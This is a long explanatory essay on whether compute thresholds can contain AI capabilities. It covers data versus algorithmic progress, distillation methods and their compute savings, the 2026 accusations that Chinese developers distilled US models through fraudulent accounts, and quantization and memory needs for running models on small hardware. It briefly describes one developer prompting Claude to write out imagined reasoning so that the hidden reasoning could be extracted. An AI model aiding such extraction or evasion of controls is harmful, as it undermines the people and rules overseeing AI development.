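A limit on training compute might also delay the discovery of new methods. At 10^15 FLOP the Transformer looked about six times as efficient as the LSTM, but some future design might look worse than its rivals until someone trains it at scale. If governments let runs keep growing and tried only to suppress algorithmic research, the larger runs would make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. It is disputed whether a limit would also slow a software intelligence explosion.

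It is still unsettled which methods save more compute at larger scales. Forethought cites two later studies of mixture-of-experts, one estimating a 7× gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20× gain at 10^20. They disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2×. The savings from post-training may depend on scale too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can't teach it much until it sometimes gets the answer right, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. Nobody has measured how the compute savings from such training change with scale.

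### Better data as the rival explanation

The other explanation for fast progress is that developers have improved their training data far more than their algorithms. Epoch AI credits the best version of this argument to the researcher Beren Millidge. Early language models learned from raw web pages, while newer ones train on filtered text and on synthetic examples that target the tasks developers care about. Progress of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

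*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a direct test. The researchers took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP (about seven hours on an H100), the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

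Together, the 2025 data and recipe improved compute efficiency by 1.57× a year over the 2019 pair. That is about 15× over six years, well short of the 44× that multiplying the separate gains would give. A rate of 3× a year would have produced more than 700×. The test left out synthetic data, post-training and newly collected expert data, so it probably misses some of the most important recent gains. It still shows that better public data saves a lot of compute in very small runs.

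Better data weakens thresholds more than a better architecture that needs scale, because filtering may help small runs most. A small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality data, whereas a large one can tolerate it and benefits from the greater volume. Forethought cites a study that found filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Anyone can also download a public dataset, so small developers benefit from work they couldn't have afforded. Proprietary data from human experts spreads less easily. Synthetic data often comes from a stronger model, in which case the savings come partly through distillation, a separate route.

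Steve Byrnes combines the two explanations in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, together account for less than a 10× improvement, or about 30% a year. The test case is nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73 to train in three hours on eight H100s. Byrnes splits this 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that uses chips more fully and 8× from better data.

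Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP. Their 40-fold saving over seven years is about 1.7× a year, close to the result of the direct test. The split is a guess, though, and Byrnes claims no expertise in training language models. One reply to the essay lists many newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, including an optimizer called Muon, with an estimated saving of about 2×. Gundlach answered that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023.

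### What small runs have gained so far

Today's small models are the strongest evidence that the savings also reach small training runs. GPT-3 and the far stronger gpt-oss-20b each took roughly 300 GPU-months to train. Both are Transformers, so the switch from the LSTM explains none of the improvement. The Chinchilla correction probably accounts for less than 10× in savings, while Epoch AI's estimate of 2–5× a year compounds to between 32× and about 3,000× over the five years between the two models. Epoch AI adds that capabilities rose in the year before its February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

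The exam results from Mertens and colleagues are even closer to the question, because the smallest successful run by a major developer ended up at only 2.5 GPU-months. Estimates like theirs, which track the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, already include any weakening of the gains at smaller scales, so discounting them for scale dependence would count that weakening twice. The main uncertainty is whether the same rate will hold for harder capabilities, and for runs smaller than anyone has yet used to reach them.

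Evidence from training runs of about 300 GPU-months or fewer suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls by 1.6× to 6× a year, which is slower than the central guess of 10× for catch-up in general. At these rates, a capability that now takes 10,000 GPU-months would take 100 after about ten years at the low end, or two and a half at the high end. The low estimate comes from public recipes and filtered web text alone. The higher estimates come from finished models, whose developers could also use post-training and the outputs of stronger models. A developer trying to stay under a threshold would use both.

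## How does distillation move a capability into a smaller model?

In distillation, a model called the student trains on the outputs of a stronger model called the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper versions for customers, and a developer can do the same with a rival's model. The student's developer only has to copy the teacher's answers, which can take a very small fraction of the compute that went into the teacher.

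### What the student trains on

Given a passage, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary pre-training, the only target is the token that actually came next in the text. The loss at that point is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss.

In the original form of distillation, the student also sees the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the other tokens. A common loss function is

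L = λ × Σ q(v) ln[q(v) / p(v)] + (1 − λ) × [−ln p(y)]

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and y is the token in the text. The sum over the whole vocabulary is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's and grows as the two differ more. The weight λ sets how much the teacher counts relative to the text.

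Suppose a sentence begins "The doctor picked up the", and the teacher gives 60% to "phone", 30% to "chart" and 10% to "scalpel". If the student gives them 30%, 30% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.6 ln 2 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.28. The raw text might contain only the word "chart", so a student learning from it would need many similar sentences to work out the proportions. The teacher supplies them all at once, which is the main reason a student learns faster from a teacher.

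Recent recipes often add a stage that trains the student on text it generates itself. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes distilling a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters into one with 4 billion. The student first trained on 20,000 teacher-generated solutions, with the two parts of the loss weighted equally. It then generated four answers to each of 50,000 prompts, and the loss became the reverse divergence, Σ p(v) ln[p(v) / q(v)]. This loss penalizes the student for favoring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. Because it is applied to the student's answers, it corrects mistakes that might never appear in the teacher's. Alibaba used a similar two-stage process for its image-and-text models, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

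Matching the teacher's probabilities requires its weights or an interface that returns those probabilities in full. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the leading companies' interfaces don't return full probabilities. In practice, only the teacher's owner can use this method, unless the teacher's weights are open.

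Most of what people now call distillation uses only text. The developer sends prompts to the teacher and trains the student on the answers with the ordinary loss. Collecting the answers requires only an account with the provider. Text carries less information than the full probabilities, but it can still be much better training material than the average web page because the developer chooses the questions and can discard wrong answers. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and built 10,750 bilingual examples for training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reuters described the project in an investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

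The most valuable text for teaching hard skills is the teacher's worked reasoning. The steps of a math solution show the student how to break the problem down and check the result, while the answer alone may be a single number, which gives the student almost nothing to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on the reasoning model of the same name, explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek collected worked reasoning. A model attempted each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the attempts that were correct and easy to read. With some examples of writing and other general tasks, the set came to 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all.

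Anyone can read the reasoning of an open-weight model, but OpenAI and Google hide their models' reasoning. Rivals look for other ways to obtain it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek prompted Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

Small student models gain most from worked reasoning because reinforcement learning does little for a model that rarely succeeds. Reinforcement learning typically gives one reward per attempt, while a worked solution gives the student a target for each of several thousand tokens.

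### How much compute it saves

The standard example is DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI interprets this as a thirty- to fortyfold reduction in compute. But BERT was a small model for classifying and analyzing text, so newer results are better evidence about current systems.

DeepSeek used its 800,000 samples to fine-tune several open-weight models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column gives C ≈ 6 × P × D for one pass through the 4.3 billion tokens.

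| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA | Distillation compute (GPU-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | – |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 0.8 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 0.4 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 0.2 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 0.04 |

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4,000 GPU-months. One H100 could train the 7-billion-parameter student on the whole dataset once in under a week. Several passes would take several times as much compute, but still a tiny fraction of what R1 took.

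These students started from Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba says it pre-trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. That implies about 3,500 GPU-months of pre-training for the 32-billion-parameter model and roughly 800 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Including pre-training, the best student took nearly as much compute as R1, because distillation replaced only the compute-intensive work of teaching a model to reason. A fairer measure of the saving is how much more pre-training an ordinary model would need to get the same score. Epoch AI finds that it would need several times as much on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude more on a set of math problems.

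The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from the same partly trained model with 8 billion parameters. Distillation reached 74.4% on AIME in 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920. If the chips were comparable to H100s, that is about 2.5 H100-months against 25. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek also got better results from distillation than from training small models with reinforcement learning. The advantage persists with newer methods. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters went from 10% to above 41% on AIME in 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning had reached about 25% by then, and 35% after 240 updates.

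All of these tests are narrow and focus heavily on math. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces compute several-fold across broader sets of skills, but it calls its evidence shoddy. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, although GPT-5-mini does much worse than GPT-5 on some other tests.

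The larger savings from distilling a narrow capability matter for thresholds because a dangerous capability may be narrow. Someone who wants a model to find software flaws doesn't need it to write poetry, so those savings may apply. But OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. A skill that depends on stored knowledge, as some work in biology might, could be harder to fit into a small student model.

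### The missing teacher compute

A distilled model depends on three amounts of compute, which Epoch AI sets out in an article written with policy researchers from Google DeepMind:

C(total) = C(teacher's training) + C(teacher's outputs) + C(student's training)

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, generate a dataset with it, and train the student, but policies typically count only the student's training. For the 7-billion-parameter student of R1, training the teacher took 4,000 GPU-months. Generating the final dataset took at least 0.3 GPU-months, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token, and discarded attempts would add to this. Training the student took roughly 800 GPU-months, nearly all of it for pre-training.

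Training R1 took four times the compute allowed by the 1,000 GPU-month limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. Its student falls under the limit, even though the student's reasoning ability came from R1. If the treaty counted only the compute used after downloading the Qwen model, the developer would record about 0.2 GPU-months, far below the 10 GPU-months at which monitoring would begin. Existing laws differ on how much of this compute they count.

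Producing the teacher's outputs usually takes little compute, but there are exceptions. Microsoft's phi-4 trained on an unusually large share of synthetic text, and producing its teacher's outputs took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The teacher's own training compute is a larger omission from the student's total, and often harder to add. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, so it could look up the teacher's compute in its own records. A developer that uses a rival's model through an online service generally has no such figure to report.

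A student's own compute understates what it can do, but adding the teacher's compute can overstate it badly. The student with 1.5 billion parameters would count as a model trained with more than 4,000 GPU-months of compute, although it solves only 29% of the AIME problems. A thousand weak students of one strong teacher would all appear to be frontier models.

### Why the student rarely passes the teacher

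The KL divergence is lowest, at zero, when the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, so that part of the loss doesn't reward the student for doing better than the teacher. Smaller students also have less capacity, and the scores in the table fall steadily as the students get smaller. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities.

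Students sometimes outperform their teachers. In the 2026 experiments with on-policy reverse distillation, a student with 0.6 billion parameters eventually beat its 8-billion-parameter teacher's score of 64.5% on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying. Ordinary distillation on the student's own answers didn't achieve this. Lambert says Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes this partly to how well Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from versions of Opus. Developers can also help a student surpass its teacher by adding information the teacher lacks, such as an answer key to filter out its mistakes, or by continuing with reinforcement learning once distillation has given the student a good start.

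Those additions take further work and compute. Distillation by itself therefore speeds up catch-up progress much more than frontier progress. It can spread a capability soon after some model has it, but someone still has to train that first model, and a threshold can still cover that training run. Slowing the leaders would also slow their followers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses this as an argument for domestic US regulation, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill from. Leading companies can also slow followers by keeping their strongest models internal or selling them only to selected customers.

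### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek, mostly aimed at coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. In June Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts.

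In September, the U.S. National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI repeated the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that names the same four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

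China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the claims were groundless. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, adds that the advisory gave no evidence. The advisory lists which American models each company allegedly used, but it doesn't include data that would let outsiders check the claims.

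Few people outside the Chinese government deny that large-scale distillation happened, but there is disagreement about how much it helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

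Lambert estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in the dataset of example answers for Olmo 3 and 4.3 billion in the one for the models distilled from R1. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. Using the data well is difficult, because outputs from a stronger teacher sometimes make a student worse.

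Lambert and Beren Millidge, who both train models, argue that the largest gains now come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Millidge describes a teacher's text as a good starting point for this stage. DeepSeek showed that a developer can do without that starting point. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples. Millidge also thinks Chinese companies could hire domestic experts to write training examples, but use American models mainly because that is much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies without large businesses to supply data.

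Two details in the advisory weaken its case. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If they are right, some of DeepSeek-V3's elevenfold saving over Llama 3.1 came from compute that American companies had paid for. But DeepSeek published that figure in December 2024, and most of the models the agencies list as its teachers, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out later, so they could have helped only later versions. The agencies also write that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But in an earlier post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, Lambert judged from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

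The timing of the catch-up also doesn't fit distillation as the main cause. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index of general capability, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns to late 2024 onward, so most of the narrowing came before them. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without the campaigns. SCSP also warns that the convergence doesn't establish a cause.

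Retraining one of these models without the American data would settle this, but nobody has published that experiment. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but probably couldn't erase it, which seems reasonable. Anthropic concludes that chip controls still matter, because distilling at scale and training on the results both take advanced chips. Lambert agrees that restricting chips would do more than trying to block distillation, since getting access to a forbidden model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs.

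The Chinese companies are large developers with their own researchers and thousands of GPUs, so they have other ways to catch up. A group with a dozen GPUs has far fewer alternatives and would depend more on distillation. It wouldn't need fraudulent accounts, because open-weight models can also serve as teachers. Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model rather than the strongest one available.

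## How small a machine can run a capable model?

A group with a dozen GPUs may not need to train a model, because it can download an open-weight one and run it. Even a leading model needs only a few GPUs to run, and smaller models run on a single gaming card. Memory is usually the limit, because a machine has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory to run it at a useful speed.

### Why running a model takes so little hardware

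For a model with P active parameters and D training tokens, training takes about 6PD operations and each token of output takes about 2P. Dividing one by the other gives

6PD / 2P = 3D

The compute used in a training run would therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on. The largest Llama 3.1 model trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute would generate about 47 trillion. One user generating 50 tokens a second would take about 30,000 years to generate that many.

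Training also takes more memory than running the finished model, because the training software stores the latest correction to each parameter and a running average of earlier ones. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with two or fewer to run the model.

Because of this asymmetry, the stricter proposals try to prevent the training of dangerous models instead of controlling their use. Once such a model exists, Barnett argues, governments would have to restrict all the hardware that could run it. Deleting the model wouldn't remove the need for restrictions, because other states couldn't verify that every copy was gone. MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep running existing models, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If one were, governments would also need to monitor inference, on much smaller clusters.

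### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed to run a model is

M = P × b / 8 + W

Here M is the memory in bytes, P is the total number of parameters, b is the number of bits used to store each parameter, and W is the working memory, which the table leaves out. Developers have usually trained models with 16 bits per parameter. GLM 5.2 is a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

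| Model size | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| 744 billion (GLM 5.2) | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 H100s at 16 bits per parameter, 13 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits. Under the strictest treaty proposals, monitoring starts at clusters of 16 H100s, so storing the parameters with fewer bits is enough to bring the largest open-weight models below that limit. The 30-billion-parameter model fits on one H100 even at 16 bits. At 4 bits, it takes up about half the memory of a 32 GB gaming card.

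Working memory uses up much of the remaining space. A Transformer stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again, so the cache grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI assumes that the cache takes about 7 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens and that other software takes about 2 GB. On those assumptions, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB, can fit a model with up to about 27 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and cost under $2,500, can fit one with up to about 40 billion.

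Longer texts lower these limits. Some reasoning models write an average of 20,000 tokens per answer, which would increase the cache to about 16 GB. The RTX 5090 would then have room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Developers have found ways to shrink the cache, so the limit may be higher for newer models.

### Quantization

Quantization reduces b, the number of bits per parameter. The software lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of the parameters and rounds each one to the nearest point. It stores only the number of the grid point, along with a scale factor s that gives the spacing:

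q = round(w / s), and later w′ = s × q

Here w is the original parameter, q is the stored whole number, and w′ is the approximation that the model uses. A simple 4-bit scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.7, the scale factor is 0.1, and a parameter of 0.33 is stored as 3 and used as 0.30.

One unusually large parameter can make rounding much less accurate for the rest of its group. If the same group also contains a 7.0, the scale factor rises to 1.0 and the 0.33 rounds to zero. Good schemes therefore divide the parameters into small groups, often of 32 to 128, and give each group its own scale factor. They may also keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. These additions take extra memory, which is why Epoch AI budgets 0.54 bytes per parameter for a 4-bit model instead of 0.5.

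Removing one bit roughly doubles the spacing between grid points. Suppose the parameters follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the grid covers three standard deviations on either side of zero. With b bits, the grid has 2^b points spaced 6σ / (2^b − 1) apart, and the typical rounding error is that spacing divided by √12.

| Bits | Grid points | Typical error as a share of σ |
|---|---|---|
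| 8 | 256 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 12% |
| 3 | 8 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 58% |

At 8 bits the error is negligible. The 12% error at 4 bits does less harm than its size suggests, because a network adds up thousands of products at each step, and upward and downward errors partly cancel. Better methods also run sample text through the model and choose the rounding so that errors in some parameters offset errors in others. At 2 bits the error is more than half the size of a typical parameter, and simple rounding usually wrecks the model. Epoch AI treats 4 bits as the usual choice for home use and notes that going much lower tends to reduce quality a lot. Small models trained on a great deal of data generally lose more quality than large ones, because they have less redundancy.

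A developer can avoid much of the loss by imitating the rounding during the last stage of training, so that the parameters adjust to it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025 with most of its parameters at slightly over 4 bits each. The model fits in 16 GB of memory. In Epoch AI's data, it matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in May 2024, on MMLU-Pro (both score 74%) and beats it on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science exam (62% to 49%). Unlike GPT-4o, however, gpt-oss-20b had the benefit of reasoning before it answered.

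Some developers now use low precision in training itself. DeepSeek trained V3 largely at 8 bits, and *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) describes how Nvidia has since pre-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in its own 4-bit format. An 8-bit operation still counts as one operation, so a training run uses up as much of a FLOP threshold as before. But lower precision weakens limits on cluster size, because an H100's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16. At best, the hidden cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in under three years instead of more than five.

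### Mixture-of-experts models

The largest open-weight models also reduce computation by using a mixture-of-experts design. This design divides many of the model's layers into separate blocks, called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token. GLM 5.2 stores 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them on any one token, so each token takes about 80 billion operations instead of 1.5 trillion.

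The memory requirement doesn't shrink, because the next token may need different experts. GLM 5.2 at 4 bits still needs roughly 400 GB of memory. Osman, whose company helps customers run models on their own hardware, says the model runs on a workstation that fits under a desk or on a server with eight professional graphics cards. That is expensive for a hobbyist, but a small company could easily afford it.

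This design makes a model cheap for a company that serves many customers, since the company needs the memory anyway and saves on computation. Someone with a single card benefits less, because a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, usually performs better at a given memory size. Epoch AI says its comparison of home hardware leans toward dense models for this reason.

Alibaba's recent Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B model stores 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. The newer Qwen 3.6-27B is dense, meaning it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token. It therefore does more computation per token, but with its parameters stored at 4 bits each, it needs about 15 GB of memory, compared with 214 GB for the older model. It beats the older model on some coding tests but loses on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

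### How far a single gaming card trails the frontier

In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any size. It fitted a trend line to each group's test scores and measured the average time gap between the lines. The single-card models trailed by 6 to 12 months, depending on the test.

| Test | Average lag | Example of a single-card model and the leading model it roughly matched |
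|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 (53, July 2025) and OpenAI's o1 (52, December 2024) |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months | Qwen3-30B-A3B (78%, April 2025) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (77%, October 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months | LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B (74%, July 2025) and o1 (75%, December 2024) |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months | Google's Gemma 3 27B (1,363, March 2025) and GPT-4o (1,343, May 2024) |

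The first three measures overlap because the index includes both exams. On LM Arena, people instead vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the votes produce a rating like those in chess. LM Arena shows the longest lag, which fits Epoch AI's main caveat that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The real lag may therefore be somewhat longer than the lag measured on the exams.

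GPT-4, to which Epoch AI attributes 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on GPQA Diamond in June 2023. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium scored 33% with 14 billion parameters, but its LM Arena rating was 1,201, below GPT-4's 1,275. Gemma 2 27B was the first single-card model in the data to pass GPT-4's LM Arena rating, about a year after GPT-4's score.

Epoch AI also assumed that 4-bit storage doesn't lower a model's scores. It used each model's 4-bit size to decide whether the model fit on a card, but took the scores from published results without correcting for rounding. On the other hand, the single-card models were improving faster on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models.

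The newest models in this comparison date from August 2025, so the lag may have changed. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the best open-weight model of any size was 6–7 months behind in hacking skills in October 2026. That model is much too big for a gaming card, so single-card models are presumably further behind.

Osman expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM 5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after he spoke, and calls this forecast conservative. It would be a different, smaller model, since GLM 5.2 itself will never fit on the card. Eighteen months is longer than the lags Epoch AI measured, even though GLM 5.2 wasn't the strongest model in the world. Osman's slower forecast is more notable because he has a commercial interest in local AI.

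A rough calculation gives a similar date. Osman cites a *Nature Machine Intelligence* study of 51 open base models on five benchmarks. It found that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every 3.5 months. Going from 744 billion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on an RTX 5090 is an 18.6-fold reduction, or 4.2 halvings, which would take about 15 months at that rate. The trend is based on the best model at each date on well-known tests, and it may not hold for long tasks with many steps. It also can't continue indefinitely, because a model with few parameters can store only so many facts.

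### The falling price of a fixed performance

Prices measure something broader than memory: everything a provider has to pay for to answer a question. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize an Epoch AI study that found the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks at different dates over three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter. If the price falls by a share d each quarter, the yearly factor is

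g = 1 / (1 − d)^4

With d = 0.47, that gives about 13× a year. Math was faster, at 16–19×, and game-based puzzles were slower, at 7–10×.

In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold drop is equivalent to at least 80× a year, which is far from typical. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75× a year, and two years later they fall at 4.7× a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins and is weak evidence about the hardware the capability needs.

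Other studies find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* puts the total fall at 5–10× a year, including the 3× from better algorithms. It also cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5× a year on one set of math problems and only 3.2× on another.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gets a much lower figure from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2×. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which canceled out the lower price per token. The result is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points.

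The studies probably disagree largely because they measure different prices. Zhu's index follows prices across the whole market, where many customers pay for well-known models, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The cheapest model matters more for compute controls, because someone who wants a particular dangerous capability can choose it. But a fall in price overstates how much a group with fixed hardware gains. Part of the 13× comes from newer chips and thinner profit margins, which don't make an old graphics card more capable. Mixture-of-experts models also lower the price without lowering the memory requirement.

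### Speed and long tasks

Fitting a model into memory doesn't guarantee that it runs fast. To produce each token, the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory, so for a single user

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the active parameters

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 GB a second. A dense 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 16 GB, all of which the chip must read to generate each token. This limits the model to about 110 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone reads. Quantization also raises this limit, since smaller parameters take less time to read.

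A larger model can be stored partly in the computer's ordinary memory, which costs less but is much slower. GLM 5.2's active parameters take up about 22 GB at 4 bits and must be read for each token, so if ordinary memory delivers 100 GB a second, the model produces fewer than five tokens a second. That speed is tolerable for a short answer, but an AI agent, which uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, might write a million tokens. This would take two and a half hours at 110 tokens a second and more than two days at five.

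Agents also need a lot of working memory because they keep long records of what they have done. At the rate Epoch AI assumes, a million tokens of text would need a cache of more than 800 GB, several times the size of most models. Newer designs need far less, but Osman still cautions that text of a model's full advertised length may not fit on a consumer card. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-step agent tasks now dominate the traffic of companies that run models. The exams behind the 6-to-12-month lag consist mostly of short questions, so they don't test whether a gaming card can handle such tasks.

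Running a model for longer can also make it more capable, since it can reason at greater length or try a problem many times. Barnett notes that if a dangerous capability required a lot of this computation, it might be possible only on large clusters, which a treaty would already monitor.

### One copy or many thousands

A large operator gets far more work out of each chip than a single user does, because a server handling many requests at once reads each parameter from memory once and applies it to all of them. The links between chips also affect performance, because a large model has to be spread over several chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore adds memory and communication between chips to the usual measure of operations per second.

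In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that broader measure, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Nearly all of this growth is in data-center hardware.

Epoch AI has also estimated how many agents that hardware could run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains that the estimate starts by converting projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, into a number of chips. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on leading models. Working around the clock, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. On cheaper models, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents.

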